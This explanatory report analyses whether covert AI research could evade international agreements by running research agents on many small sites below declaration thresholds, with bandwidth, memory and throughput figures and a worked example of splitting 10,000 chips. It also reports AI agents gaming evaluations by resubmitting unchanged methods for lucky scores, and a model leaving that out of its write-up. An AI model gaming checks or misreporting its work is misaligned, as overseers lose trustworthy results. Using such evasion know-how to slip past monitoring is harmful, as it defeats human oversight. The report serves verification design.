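# Splitting AI research agent workloads across many small dispersed sites

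## What is a dispersed covert research effort, and why would it trouble an AI agreement?

A dispersed covert research effort is a secret attempt to improve AI by running automated AI researchers at many small computing sites instead of in one large data center. The idea is hypothetical. It matters for international AI agreements because most proposed agreements depend on controlling hardware, and large groups of chips are the easiest hardware to find. If a prohibited program could run on small groups of chips, inspectors looking for large ones might miss it.

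### Chips, models and research agents

AI systems run on specialized processors called AI chips, which do huge numbers of simple calculations at once. The system itself, called a model, is a large file of numbers known as weights. Training changes those weights through repeated computation over data. In pretraining, the developer feeds the model enormous amounts of text and adjusts the weights after each batch. In reinforcement learning, which comes later, the model attempts tasks, a scoring procedure grades the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to make good attempts more likely. Each recorded attempt is called a rollout. Inference means running a trained model to produce output without changing its weights, as when a chatbot answers a question.

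A research agent is a model that runs in a loop with tools. It plans, writes code, launches experiments, reads the results and decides what to try next. The agent's reasoning is inference, but its experiments may involve training other models.

Chips vary in speed, so analysts count capacity in a common unit. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, by the research organization Epoch AI, defines one H100-equivalent as the peak performance of a single Nvidia H100 chip. A site is one physical location whose chips share fast local links, and a cluster is a group of chips linked in that way. Data usually travels between sites over the ordinary internet, at a much lower rate called the inter-site bandwidth.

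### Why agreements watch large clusters

One of the most detailed draft agreements is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US nonprofit. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would prohibit training runs above a set amount of computation, restrict some kinds of AI research, and allow clusters above a declaration threshold (16 H100-equivalents in the draft) only in monitored facilities. Scher and colleagues consider this practical because AI chips are expensive and specialized, and frontier development needs thousands of them.

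Frontier training has also needed those chips close together, as *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) explains. During training, a developer runs many copies of the model at once, each on a different portion of the data. Each copy works out its gradients, the changes to the weights that its data suggests, and the copies must combine their gradients before the next step. For a large model, that can mean moving more than a terabyte per step, with steps perhaps ten seconds apart. Developers have therefore packed their chips into single campuses with very fast internal networks.

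Such campuses are easy to spot because they use so much power that they need power lines and cooling equipment that satellites can photograph. Epoch AI put the leading data centers of mid-2024 at about 100,000 H100-equivalents and the most powerful one of 2026, xAI's Colossus 2, at 1.4 million. The 99 sites in Epoch AI's *Data centers* have a combined capacity of 15.7 gigawatts for computing equipment alone, and the largest can each draw more than 1 gigawatt, enough for a city the size of San Diego.

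Small sites lack these signs. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide enforcement into three tasks: keeping monitored chips from prohibited uses, bringing newly made chips under monitoring, and finding existing chips that are outside it, known as hidden capacity. They expect the search for hidden capacity to fail first as the computing needed for a violation shrinks. They estimate that satellites can still find most undisguised sites of about 10,000 H100-equivalents, but that detection gets much harder below that size. A search method's detection floor is the smallest undeclared site it can reliably find. If the declaration threshold is below that floor, the agreement forbids sites that searchers may be unable to find.

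Scher and colleagues acknowledge a second gap in their draft. Its framework concentrates on preventing training, but they accept that once an AI can substantially automate AI development, an agreement would have to control inference too, which would require more invasive measures. How soon that will happen is now the most disputed question in the subject.

### How much AI research AI already does

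*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a July 2025 workshop where experts discussed automating AI research. It cites a small study that divided the work into creating hypotheses, designing experiments, running them, analyzing results, communicating, and studying others' work. At the time, AI helped most with the engineering in the middle of that list.

It has since taken over much of the engineering. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026 the company's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase. The same essay describes an experiment closely relevant to dispersal, in which a group of Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents proposed hypotheses, tested them and shared findings. They closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's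 performance and the best achievable result, while two human researchers had closed about 23% in roughly a week. The agents needed 800 cumulative hours and about $18,000 of computing, a tiny sum for frontier development. But humans had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models.

AI models seem weaker at research judgment than at engineering. Anthropic asked its models to suggest a better next step at 129 moments when a researcher had gone down a wrong path, and its best model beat the human choice 64% of the time. On a separate set of moments where the human's move had been strong, the models did better only about 20% of the time. Jack Clark, in *Import AI 467*, describes a harder test, in which researchers gave an agent the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked the papers' authors to review its work.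 The agent handled the engineering, but both reviewers rejected the work, saying that the experiments were poorly motivated and the contribution wasn't novel. Two papers are a small sample, but the agent committed early to a narrow path and struggled to back out of it, and adding more agents might not fix those failures.

Observers also disagree on whether automation has sped up progress overall. In August, Fist, Khan and colleagues noted in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (2026) that Anthropic's measurements showed its newest models on a steeper trend, while Epoch AI's independent measurements showed no recent acceleration. A month later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors.

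A covert program could trouble an agreement even without fully automating its research. Scher and colleagues rely partly on few people being able to do frontier research (they estimate thousands or tens of thousands), because inspectors can interview them and they can blow the whistle. If a handful of people can direct agents that do the rest, there are fewer people to interview. *The Closing Window* (2026), a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, also predicts that restrictions on human researchers will work far less well once AI can automate the research.

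Laboratories and governments now discuss limits on the pace of automated AI development. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed legislation that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors without human help. Amodei rejects a halt as infeasible and undesirable. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, he wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new frontier model may help improve the next, and Anthropic has begun with its own 14-day wait.

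Governments have gone less far. In September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. A binding international limit on automated research is still a proposal, so its designers have time to ask whether dispersal would defeat it.

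### The argument in six steps

The case that it would runs as follows.

1. **Research agents do valuable AI research.** The evidence is good for well-specified problems and thin for open-ended ones. A further doubt is how far the value of their work depends on large experiments, which belongs with the question of which parts of AI research are hard to split across sites.

2. **Running those agents is mostly inference.** This holds for the agents' reasoning. It may not hold for the experiments they launch, some of which train models, so the same question about splitting tests this step as well.

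3. **Inference needs little inter-site bandwidth.** Each copy of a model takes in text and puts out text without consulting the other copies. On a small test cluster, Sarbakysh and Moskvin measured about 100,000 times less traffic between machines for inference than for training. A site must still have enough chips to run a capable model at all, and what each site needs in network capacity and hardware decides how small it can be.

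4. **An organizer can therefore divide the work among sites that each fall below any declaration threshold.** Dividing the work does not reduce the total number of chips. The step also assumes that scattered agents can add up to a research program, which raises two questions: whether anyone can gather their results to train a better model, and whether the work could run on rented computing capacity without the provider noticing.

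5. **Small sites are hard to find.** Even without any concealment, the public record thins out at the lower end. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's warning that data centers under 100 megawatts attract less reporting and could add up to a significant amount of computing. How small a site must be before searches miss it is one question. Whether a network of many sites is easier or harder to discover than a single large one is another, since every extra site brings its own equipment, people and paperwork.

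6. **Thresholds based on site size therefore fail.** What dispersal does to such thresholds depends on all five steps before it.

The word "any" in the fourth step may be too strong, because a low enough threshold might exclude every site that can run a frontier model. The organizer would then have to use weaker agents or break the rule at every site. The conclusion also applies only to rules that begin with the size of a site. It does not cover chip accounting, which tracks chips from the factory to their owner and location, whatever building they end up in.

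### From dispersed training to dispersed inference

The published debate has mostly been about a different form of dispersal, in which the sites jointly train one model. Low-communication training methods such as DiLoCo make this easier because each site trains separately and the sites combine their changes only occasionally. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* finds that training of this kind is growing about twentyfold a year and is technically feasible at frontier scale. However, it judges that decentralized developers are unlikely to gather frontier amounts of computing this decade. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) treats the spread of training over many smaller clusters as a challenge for inspections, but adds that whistleblower programs and chain-of-custody checks on chips could still work.

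The inference version of this worry has to be pieced together from work written for other purposes. Scher and colleagues concede that automated research would call for controls on inference. The contrast in network traffic comes from Sarbakysh and Moskvin, who were testing a way to monitor known clusters, not to find hidden ones. Koopmanschap and Barten describe the limits of detection. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* comes close to the central worry. Its author sees no fundamental reason why limits on bandwidth would necessarily slow AI research if developers already have AI that can quickly create new algorithms.

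*The Closing Window* suggests an objection to the inference version. If dangerous amounts of inference need a lot of computing, they may be feasible only on large clusters that inspectors already monitor. This objection assumes that a large amount of inference has to happen in one place, which contradicts steps three and four. Neither the objection nor the reply has been fully tested, because separate lines of work measure how agents perform and how well searchers find small sites.

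### States and private groups

The covert actor could be a government or a private group, and the two pose different problems. Scher and colleagues worry chiefly about states, both those that stay outside an agreement and those that join it and then run a secret program. A state can place chips on military land, and *The Closing Window* points out that governments unwilling to admit inspectors to military data centers may also keep them out of classified research programs. A state may also have less need to disperse its chips if it can hide a large facility. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines one such possibility, undeclared facilities on the seabed.

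A private group has fewer places to hide than a state, and it has to evade its own government as well as foreign ones. Under the draft from Scher and colleagues, domestic law enforcement would join intelligence agencies in locating chips. When a violation needs less computing, more actors can afford one, as Koopmanschap and Barten note, and private groups become a greater concern. Such a group may be limited to small sites or rented capacity. National authorities can demand records from the cloud companies, utilities and chip sellers it deals with. When the covert actor is a state, those authorities may be running the program themselves, and other governments have to rely on inspections, defectors and their own intelligence.

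## What does each site need in network capacity and hardware?

A site that runs research agents can manage with an ordinary internet connection, but it needs a lot of expensive memory. Published calculations and measurements support the third step of the argument for dispersal, that inference needs little bandwidth between sites. Small sites are limited by their internal hardware, because each site must hold a whole copy of a model, the chips that share the copy need very fast links to each other, and small groups of chips usually do less work per chip than large groups.

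### Why copies exchange data in training but not in inference

Copies of a model in training must combine their gradients before every new step. Each weight has one gradient value, so a full set is about as large as the model. Without this exchange, the copies would diverge and the developer would end up with many poorly trained models.

Inference doesn't change the model's weights, so the copies have no updates to combine, and only text has to enter or leave the site. A model processes text as tokens (word fragments, each represented by a number) and generates new ones one at a time.

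Sarbakysh and Moskvin calculated the difference for DeepSeek-R1, a publicly downloadable model with 671 billion weights.

- **Training:** 671 billion gradients × 2 bytes = 1.342 TB per step. With ten seconds per step, each copy sends about 134 GB every second and receives as much.
- **Inference:** 72 chips × 10,000 tokens per second × 2 bytes = 1.44 MB per second.

The training figure is about 93,000 times the inference figure, even though the inference figure assumes 10,000 tokens per second per chip, which is a high estimate. The inference figure of 1.44 MB/s is about 12 Mbit/s. Chen, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Generative Inference of LLM at Internet Scales with Multi-Dimensional Communication Optimization*, put home connections at 20 to 500 Mbit/s, so even a slow one could carry the text for all 72 chips. Carrying the gradients would take more than 2,000 of the fastest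 home connections.

Scher and Thiergart (2024) had earlier calculated an even wider gap in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. They used Meta's Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion parameters and trained in groups of 128 H100s. Each group would have to send 131 GB of gradients per second for training, against 85 KB of text per second for inference, a ratio of about 1.5 million. Most of the difference between the two estimates comes from serving speed. Scher and Thiergart assumed about 310 tokens per second per chip, extrapolating from a test on 16 chips, and they called that extrapolation a major source of error. Faster serving narrows the gap because it sends out more text, but serving would have to become roughly another hundred times faster, with training unchanged, to bring the newer ratio down to 1,000.

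Both calculations assume that copies average their gradients after every step. Low-communication training doesn't require this, which matters mainly for whether scattered sites can train a better model together.

### Measurements of the gap

Sarbakysh and Moskvin measured their ratio of about 100,000 on two machines, each with two A100s (the Nvidia generation before the H100), connected by a 100 Gbit/s Ethernet link. For training, they fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 for 400 steps across all four chips, then did the same with another small model. For inference, they ran the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 inside one machine and sent it a steady stream of questions. A monitor on each machine sampled the traffic every 15 seconds.

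Training traffic averaged about 1 GB/s in the main comparison and 2 to 3 GB/s in other runs. Inference averaged about 10 kB/s. Image generation used more, with peaks near 700 kB/s, while video generation used less because each clip needs so much computing. During inference, only loading the model onto the chips at the start exceeded the tested limit of 1 MB/s.

The measured ratio is close to the calculated one, but the match is partly luck. The researchers sent only one request every two seconds in their text-summary runs, and busier chips would have moved more text. Their training runs used small models on a link far slower than the links in a frontier cluster. Each model also fit on one or two chips, so the test left out the heavy traffic between chips when one copy of a model spans many of them.

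DeepSeek AI Insights' *DeepSeek-V3 / R1 Reasoning System Overview* (2025) reports that over 24 hours in February 2025, DeepSeek's public service ran its V3 and R1 models on an average of 226.75 servers with eight chips each, or about 1,800 chips. The models took in 608 billion tokens and produced 168 billion. At two bytes per token, that comes to 1.55 TB of text in a day, or about 18 MB/s for the whole service. One copy of R1 in training would send nearly as much data in a single ten-second step as the whole service handled in that day.

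### What research agents add

Research agents take in far more text than chatbots do. They work through code, error messages and experiment logs, and the model receives the accumulated history again at every turn. The best public data cover coding agents, which do similar work. *Agentic Benchmark for LLM Inference*, from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tests AI hardware, uses 393 recorded coding sessions. The median request has 142,016 input tokens and 444 output tokens, and 44% of the sessions include sub-agents, which the main agent launches to do part of a task.

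Hardly any of that input is new. Serving software saves its intermediate results for earlier tokens in a key-value (KV) cache, so it can process only what the last turn added. In an illustrative session from SemiAnalysis' *AgentX v1.0 methodology*, the final request has a context of 236,500 tokens. The cache covers 234,900 of them, leaving 1,600 new tokens to process, and the model writes 390. At two bytes per token, the new input is about 3 KB. Even sending the whole context again would take less than half a megabyte, so long contexts barely change what a site needs from its internet connection.

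Code and logs also add little to the network capacity a site needs. If an agent's tools run at the same site as the model, its files stay there, and only the assignment and the results have to travel. If the tools run elsewhere, their output crosses the internet as text. Large datasets and newly trained models take much more capacity to move, but they come from the agents' experiments, not their reasoning.

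The largest transfer is the model itself. At one byte per parameter, R1's weights take up 671 GB. A 100 Mbit/s connection carries 12.5 MB per second, so the download takes about 15 hours. A model with 2.8 trillion parameters, among the largest that anyone can now download, would take about two and a half days at the same precision. Each site has to repeat the download only when the organizer switches to a newer model. The need for this transfer also makes it harder to use bandwidth limits for verification. Scher and Thiergart use a cap of 1 Mbit/s between groups of chips as an illustration, and calculate that loading Llama through it would take about 75 days. They would therefore allow high bandwidth occasionally, for example once every 48 hours.

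Long contexts mainly strain memory, because the KV cache has to share space with the model's weights. In *AgentX*, Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) replayed coding sessions on eight-chip servers running the 1.6-trillion-parameter DeepSeek V4 Pro. A server with Nvidia B200 chips could hold about 22 million tokens of context in fast memory. With 196 simultaneous sessions, 73% of the needed context was in fast memory and nearly 20% was in slower memory. The B300 chip has 50% more memory, but a B300 server could hold nearly twice as much context, about 43 million tokens, because the weights took up the same space on both servers and left all the extra memory for context. With 384 simultaneous sessions, 91% of the needed context was in the B300 server's fast memory.

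The cache also ties a session to one place. In another test, requests sometimes reached a chip that didn't hold their session's cache. The server then reused only 28.8% of earlier work, when 96% was possible, and recomputed the rest. Moving a session between sites would also force this recomputation, so the natural way to divide the work is to keep each session at one site.

### How much memory a site needs

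A copy of R1 at one byte per parameter doesn't fit in one server of eight H100s, which have 80 GB each and 640 GB together. Two such servers have 1,280 GB, which leaves about 600 GB for the KV cache and working space. That 1,280 GB total could also serve as a declaration threshold. SGLang's *DeepSeek V3.1*, a guide from the makers of popular serving software, likewise recommends two eight-H100 servers for a later model of the same size, or one server of eight H200s, which have more memory per chip.

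Compression reduces the minimum hardware a site needs. Storing each parameter in half a byte shrinks R1 to about 336 GB, and SGLang lists a single eight-chip H100 server as enough for versions of that kind. The loss of quality may be small. Patel, Quilici and Shan (2026) found in *InferenceX v2* that the one-byte version of R1 scored only very slightly higher than the half-byte version. But they used a school-level mathematics test that current models have nearly mastered, and they warn that real users can see worse results than such scores suggest. No one has published a comparison for long research tasks, where small errors might add up.

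Newer chips also reduce the number of GPUs needed to run a model. Wccftech's *CoreWeave Demonstrates 6X GPU Througput With NVIDIA GB300 NVL72 Vs H100* describes a test by the cloud company CoreWeave in which R1 needed 16 H100s but only four GB300s.

Larger models raise the minimum hardware for a site again. Kimi K3, a Chinese model with 2.8 trillion parameters, doesn't fit in one eight-chip B200 server. Even at half a byte per parameter, its weights take up 1.4 TB, more than sixteen H100s can hold. Quilici and colleagues use K3 as a stand-in for Anthropic's largest models, which they believe are of similar size. If they are right, a site of sixteen H100s could run the previous generation's best models in full, but could run today's best only in some reduced form. An organizer who stayed within the draft agreement's threshold of 16 H100-equivalents might therefore already have to use weaker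 agents.

The minimum hardware each site needs rises and falls over time, and an agreement has to last for years. The minimum falls as developers find ways to get the same ability from smaller models and as each new chip has more memory than the last.

### Why small sites get less from each chip

A site must at least be able to hold a model, but how much work it gets from its chips depends on how many requests it can process together.

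To produce a token, a chip must read the relevant weights from memory, which often takes longer than the calculation. Serving software therefore processes requests in batches, so that one reading of the weights produces a token for every request in the batch. Larger batches yield more tokens per chip, but each request waits longer for its next token. In one configuration from SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*, speeding up each user's output from about 25 to 260 tokens per second cut each chip's total output from about 5,900 tokens per second to 200.

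R1's design makes large batches especially valuable. It is a mixture-of-experts model, in which most layers contain many blocks of weights, called experts, and each token passes through only a few. Each of these layers in R1 has 256 experts, and each token goes to eight of them plus one that all tokens share. Only 37 billion of the 671 billion parameters are used for each token, according to vLLM, another serving-software project. But the tokens in a batch go to different experts, so the chips must have all the experts ready, and in a small batch each expert processes only a few tokens.

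The usual remedy is expert parallelism, which spreads the experts over many chips and sends each token to the chips that hold the experts selected for it. Patel and colleagues find that when 32 chips share one copy of R1, each chip reads about 21 billion parameters, whereas with separate groups of eight chips, each group has to read all 670 billion. Sharing one copy also leaves more memory free for the KV cache, which allows larger batches.

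Expert parallelism, which spreads a model's experts across chips, requires very fast links. Tokens must travel to their experts and back at every layer, which in R1 means about 120 exchanges per token. Inside one of Nvidia's 72-chip racks, each chip can send 900 GB per second to the others. Between racks, the rate falls to about 50 GB per second. A 100 Mbit/s internet connection is 72,000 times slower than the links inside the rack, so expert parallelism is practical only within a single site.

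Three sets of measurements suggest how much this costs a small site, and they give quite different answers.

*Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025), a report by the open-source research group LMSYS on tests with 96 H100s, shows the largest penalty for small sites. The team first ran the model in six separate groups of 16 chips, so its baseline is a good model of a minimal site. It then pooled the chips, using 72 for the output test and 32 for the input test. Pooling raised output 5.2-fold, to 22,282 tokens per second for each eight-chip server, and input speed up to 3.3-fold. LMSYS attributes the output gain largely to batches four times as large, which a 16-chip site couldn't match. It attributes the input gain mostly to better software, much of which a small site could also use. The 5.2-fold difference is therefore closer to an upper limit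 on the penalty for small sites, at least for H100s.

With newer chips, the penalty for using small servers is much smaller at low speeds. SemiAnalysis' *GB200 NVL72 vs B200 on DeepSeek R1 670B* compares 72-chip racks with eight-chip servers. When each user receives 25 tokens per second, the rack produces only 15% more per chip. Its advantage grows to 4.4-fold at 125 tokens per second, then shrinks to nothing at about 250, where batches are so small that eight chips can handle them. Agents could run at the slow end when no one is waiting for their answers. That speed could also suit many human users, since DeepSeek's own service delivered 20 to 22 tokens per second, according to Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* (2025). However, the eight-chip servers in this comparison had fast network links to one another, and some processed input while others generated output, so an isolated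 server would probably do worse.

A test designed around agents puts the penalty in between. Daniel Vaughan's *AA-AgentPerf and the Infrastructure Bottleneck* (2026) reports how many agents each system could support per megawatt of power, as measured by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. A rack of GB300s supported 61,354 agents per megawatt, about three times the 21,053 supported by eight-chip B300 servers. Quilici and colleagues, who also tested agent workloads, found a smaller advantage for racks. On one model, the eight-chip servers produced more for the money, partly because the software that routes requests in a rack had become a bottleneck. Engineers are still tuning this software from month to month, so all of these ratios are likely to change.

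The generation of the chips matters at least as much as the size of the site, and measuring capacity in H100-equivalents misses some of that difference. The H200 has the same peak computing speed as the H100, so each counts as one unit. But at 50 tokens per second per user, SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on H100* gives a total of 74 tokens per second per chip, while SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on H200* gives 982. Memory is probably the reason, since R1 fits in one H200 server but not in one H100 server. The gap narrows when users can wait longer, to about twofold at each chip's peak throughput.

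The same problem has already come up in export policy. IFP, a US think tank, warned in 2025 that Nvidia's H20 chip, which US rules then allowed in China, was slow at training but 20% faster than the H100 at inference. Results depend heavily on the set-up. In LMSYS's *Together with SGLang* (2025), an eight-chip H20 server produced 5,700 output tokens per second, about a quarter of the rate of the pooled H100s, though with inputs twice as long. A count of chips weighted by peak computing speed is therefore a rough guide to how many agents a site can run, and the estimate can be too high or too low.

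US rules barred the use of H20 chips in Chinese supercomputers above a certain size. To stay under the limit, three Chinese companies that had ordered about 1.3 million H20s would have had to spread them over around 500 data centers. IFP considered that unlikely because AI data centers gain so much from scale. The inference is reasonable for companies competing on cost, but a government running a secret program might accept a large loss of efficiency to stay hidden.

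### Stretching one copy across several sites

A site with too little memory for a whole model could still hold part of one. A model's layers run in sequence, so different machines can each hold a few consecutive layers and pass intermediate results, called activations, to the next machine. Petals, a system from 2022, does this over the internet with volunteers' computers. *Optimizing Resource Allocation for Geographically-Distributed Inference by Large Language Models* (2025) cites evidence that Petals is much faster than the main alternative for a machine short of memory, fetching weights from ordinary memory or disk whenever the chip needs them.

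Splitting one copy of a model across sites gives up most of inference's advantage in bandwidth. Chen and colleagues used Petals to run a 30-billion-parameter model on three gaming chips, first within a data center and then across Maryland, North Carolina and Pennsylvania. Network transfers took 17.8% of the running time in the data center and 56.6% across the three states. Each machine passed on 416 KB per step for a batch of 32 requests, or about 13 KB per token. A token sent as text takes about two bytes, so splitting the model increased traffic more than 6,000-fold.

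Later systems recover part of the loss. BloomBee, built by Chen and colleagues, compresses the activations and sends data while computing. Over simulated 20 Mbit/s links, it produced 67 tokens per second across 32 requests, or about two per request. This was 1.76 times as many as Petals. With chips in California, New Jersey and Canada and links of roughly 300 to 600 Mbit/s, it produced 108 tokens per second, against 89 for Petals. Good connections therefore make it workable to stretch a small model across sites with slow chips. Faster chips would spend more of their time waiting for data. The largest model in these tests had 65 billion parameters, a tenth of R1's size, so how a frontier model would perform is unknown.

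Tong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Parallax*, found that sending activations between regions can take much longer than the computing itself. Their scheduler, built for scattered computers, therefore keeps each copy of a model within a single region and divides it among as few machines as possible. It adds capacity by adding whole copies, which don't need to communicate with each other while they answer requests. For a covert network, too, the practical unit is a site large enough for a complete model.

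### A running example

Suppose a covert program has 10,000 H100-equivalents, the size at which Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites can still find most undisguised sites. That is about five and a half times the average number of chips behind DeepSeek's public service in early 2025. The program could keep its chips at one site or divide them among 10 sites of 1,000, 100 sites of 100, or 625 sites of 16. The table assumes that all the chips are H100s and that each copy of R1 runs on 16 of them. The traffic column uses Sarbakysh and Moskvin's figure of 10,000 tokens per second per chip, far more than H100s achieve, so actual traffic would be lower.

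| Layout | Memory per site | Copies of R1 per site | Text traffic per site, at most | Weights to deliver to all sites | Room for a 2.8-trillion-parameter model at half a byte each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 site of 10,000 | 800 TB | 625 | 200 MB/s | 0.67 TB | Yes |
| 10 sites of 1,000 | 80 TB | 62 | 20 MB/s | 6.7 TB | Yes |
| 100 sites of 100 | 8 TB | 6 | 2 MB/s | 67 TB | Yes |
| 625 sites of 16 | 1.28 TB | 1 | 0.32 MB/s | 419 TB | No |

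Bandwidth doesn't rule out any of these layouts. A site with 100 chips would need at most 16 Mbit/s for its text, and a site with 16 chips would need less than 3 Mbit/s. Sending the weights to 625 sites means transferring a lot of data in total, but the sites can download at the same time, so it still takes about 15 hours at 100 Mbit/s each.

Dividing the chips into sites of 100 should also reduce efficiency only slightly, because each site is still bigger than the 72-chip pool that LMSYS used to produce output. The loss comes from going from 100 chips per site to 16. If LMSYS's 5.2-fold difference applied, the 625 small sites would produce as much output as about 1,900 pooled H100s. If the difference were only the 15% that SemiAnalysis measured on newer chips at low speed, they would match about 8,700. The smallest sites also couldn't hold a model of K3's size, so they would probably run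 weaker agents as well as fewer of them.

These figures cover only the agents' own reasoning. Any experiment an agent launches uses chips from the same 10,000, and an experiment that trains a model also produces gradient traffic, which inference does not.

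## Which parts of AI research are hard to split across sites?

Reading, planning and small experiments are easy to split across sites. Working on shared code and judging which results to believe are harder to split. A single large experiment needs a large site, unless several sites can train one model together over the internet. How much dispersal would hinder AI research therefore depends mostly on how much AI progress comes from large experiments, and researchers disagree about that.

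Sites can exchange text so easily that distance barely affects what agents can tell one another. Coordinating many agents adds a lot of overhead for other reasons, and a program in a single building would face most of the same overhead.

### Dividing a task among several agents

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested when a team of agents does better than one agent. The researchers ran models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, alone and in four kinds of team, for 260 combinations. In an independent team, the agents work without communicating, and a final step joins their answers without checking them. A centralized team has a lead agent that assigns the work and reviews it. In a decentralized team, the agents debate each other, and a hybrid team has both a lead agent and some direct discussion. Teams and single agents had the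 same total computing budget, so each agent in a larger team did less work.

The last two columns show how much better or worse the teams did, relative to the single agent's score.

| Task | Single agent's score | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% (centralized) | +57% (independent) |
| Research on the web | 31.8% | +9.2% (decentralized) | −35% (independent) |
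| Office tasks with many tools | 62.9% | +5.6% (decentralized) | −11% (independent) |
| Command-line work | 34.4% | +1.7% (independent) | −19.2% (centralized) |
| Repairing real software | 52.2% | −2.1% (hybrid) | −14.9% (independent) |
| Step-by-step planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% (hybrid) | −70.0% (independent) |

Teams did 0.3% worse than single agents on average across all the tasks. They did well at financial analysis because one agent could read regulatory news while another went through company filings. In Minecraft, each step depends on the one before, and teams wasted effort inventing subtasks. To craft one object, a team had one agent look up the recipe and another check an inventory that every agent could already see.

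A literature review resembles the financial task, since agents can read different papers at the same time. Research coding is closer to software repair, where no kind of team did better than a single agent. Kim and colleagues found that adding agents tended to make results worse once a single agent could solve more than about 45% of the tasks. Today's models are much stronger than the best ones in their study (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5), so teams may now help on fewer tasks.

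The study also found that coordination added 58% to the work of independent teams and 515% to that of hybrid ones. Roughly 40% to 50% of the agents' work overlapped. Agents can also act on stale information. Kim and colleagues cite earlier research in which agents' pictures of a shared environment overlapped by only 34% after ten interactions.

The researchers reported that independent teams amplify errors 17.2-fold and centralized teams 4.4-fold. These figures are estimates, based on the agents' logs, of the extra work that coordination failures cause. In their final answers, though, teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents. Once the researchers accounted for other features of the teams, the spread of errors no longer predicted performance.

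These teams had at most four agents. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) studied larger teams that built web applications. The number of tokens each agent used fell as the team grew to about eight agents, then rose as coordination took up more of the work. Token use is a poor measure of the quality of the work, and the best size for a research team could be different.

Eight agents fit easily at one small site, since a single eight-chip server can handle far more than eight sessions at once. A whole team could therefore work at one site on its own copy of the code, and agents at different sites would seldom make conflicting changes to the same files. Agreement designers can't rely on coordination problems to make small sites useless.

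Laboratories have reported successes with teams of agents, though usually with people involved. Google Research's *Advancing science & engineering with Antigravity's /teamwork* (2026) describes results in mathematics, chemistry, systems software and machine-learning engineering, all produced in collaboration with human experts.

### Sharing findings between teams

Teams at separate sites would still gain from learning what the others had tried. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) gives some idea of how much. Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each of ten faults that small open models exhibit, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong). Over a run of up to 48 hours, each agent repeatedly proposed a training method, wrote the code, trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one H200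 chip and sent it to a separate evaluator for a score. The agents posted their results and code to a shared forum, and a leaderboard ranked all the methods.

The agents working on sycophancy closed 23.3% of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one with the forum, and 17.1% without it. This is weak evidence because each figure comes from a single run. The complete system closed 29.4% in a separate comparison, which tested the value of a literature review, so its two results differ by about as much as the forum's apparent effect. If the benefit is real, dispersed sites could have it too, since the forum held only text and code.

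The agents proposed similar methods despite the forum. For sycophancy, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and for power seeking, 95% relied on another standard technique. Starting the five agents from different human ideas didn't improve the results. Agents that run the same model and read the same literature may keep having the same ideas, even if they all work at one site. If so, the hundredth team would add much less than the second.

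### Judging results

Judging is easy to split across sites when scoring is automated, because every site can run the same tests. Chen, Wen and Kirchner chose their ten faults partly because they allow automated scoring. Even so, the researchers confirmed that their agents cheated in 39 of the 1,601 attempts they examined (2.4%). In most of these cases, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score through random variation.

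Checking takes substantial work at a larger scale. Each team of five agents produced roughly 150 scored methods. If 100 sites each hosted one such team, they would produce about 15,000 methods in two days. At the same rate, about 360 of those would involve cheating. Someone would also have to decide which of the remaining methods deserved a larger test.

Agents do worse when they have to find something new. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test in which two models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, had to invent a training technique. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours for experiments and no internet access. Epoch AI compared their results with a technique that human researchers had recently published and that neither model had seen. Fable 5 achieved none of the human technique's gains. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of them, after an adjustment for how much its method slowed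 training, and seems to have done so by copying older methods.

Both models reran nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance. Fable 5 mentioned this only in passing in its write-up, and GPT-5.6 Sol left it out. Owen and Bye conclude that a person would have to check all of the agents' research carefully. Newer models that had apparently memorized the human paper still couldn't match its results, so carrying out ideas was difficult, as well as coming up with them.

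The test covers only one invention, but a small site could have run the same experiments, since sixteen chips can supply 3,000 GPU-hours in about eight days. A program with hundreds of sites would have to check hundreds of such reports, some of which would be misleading.

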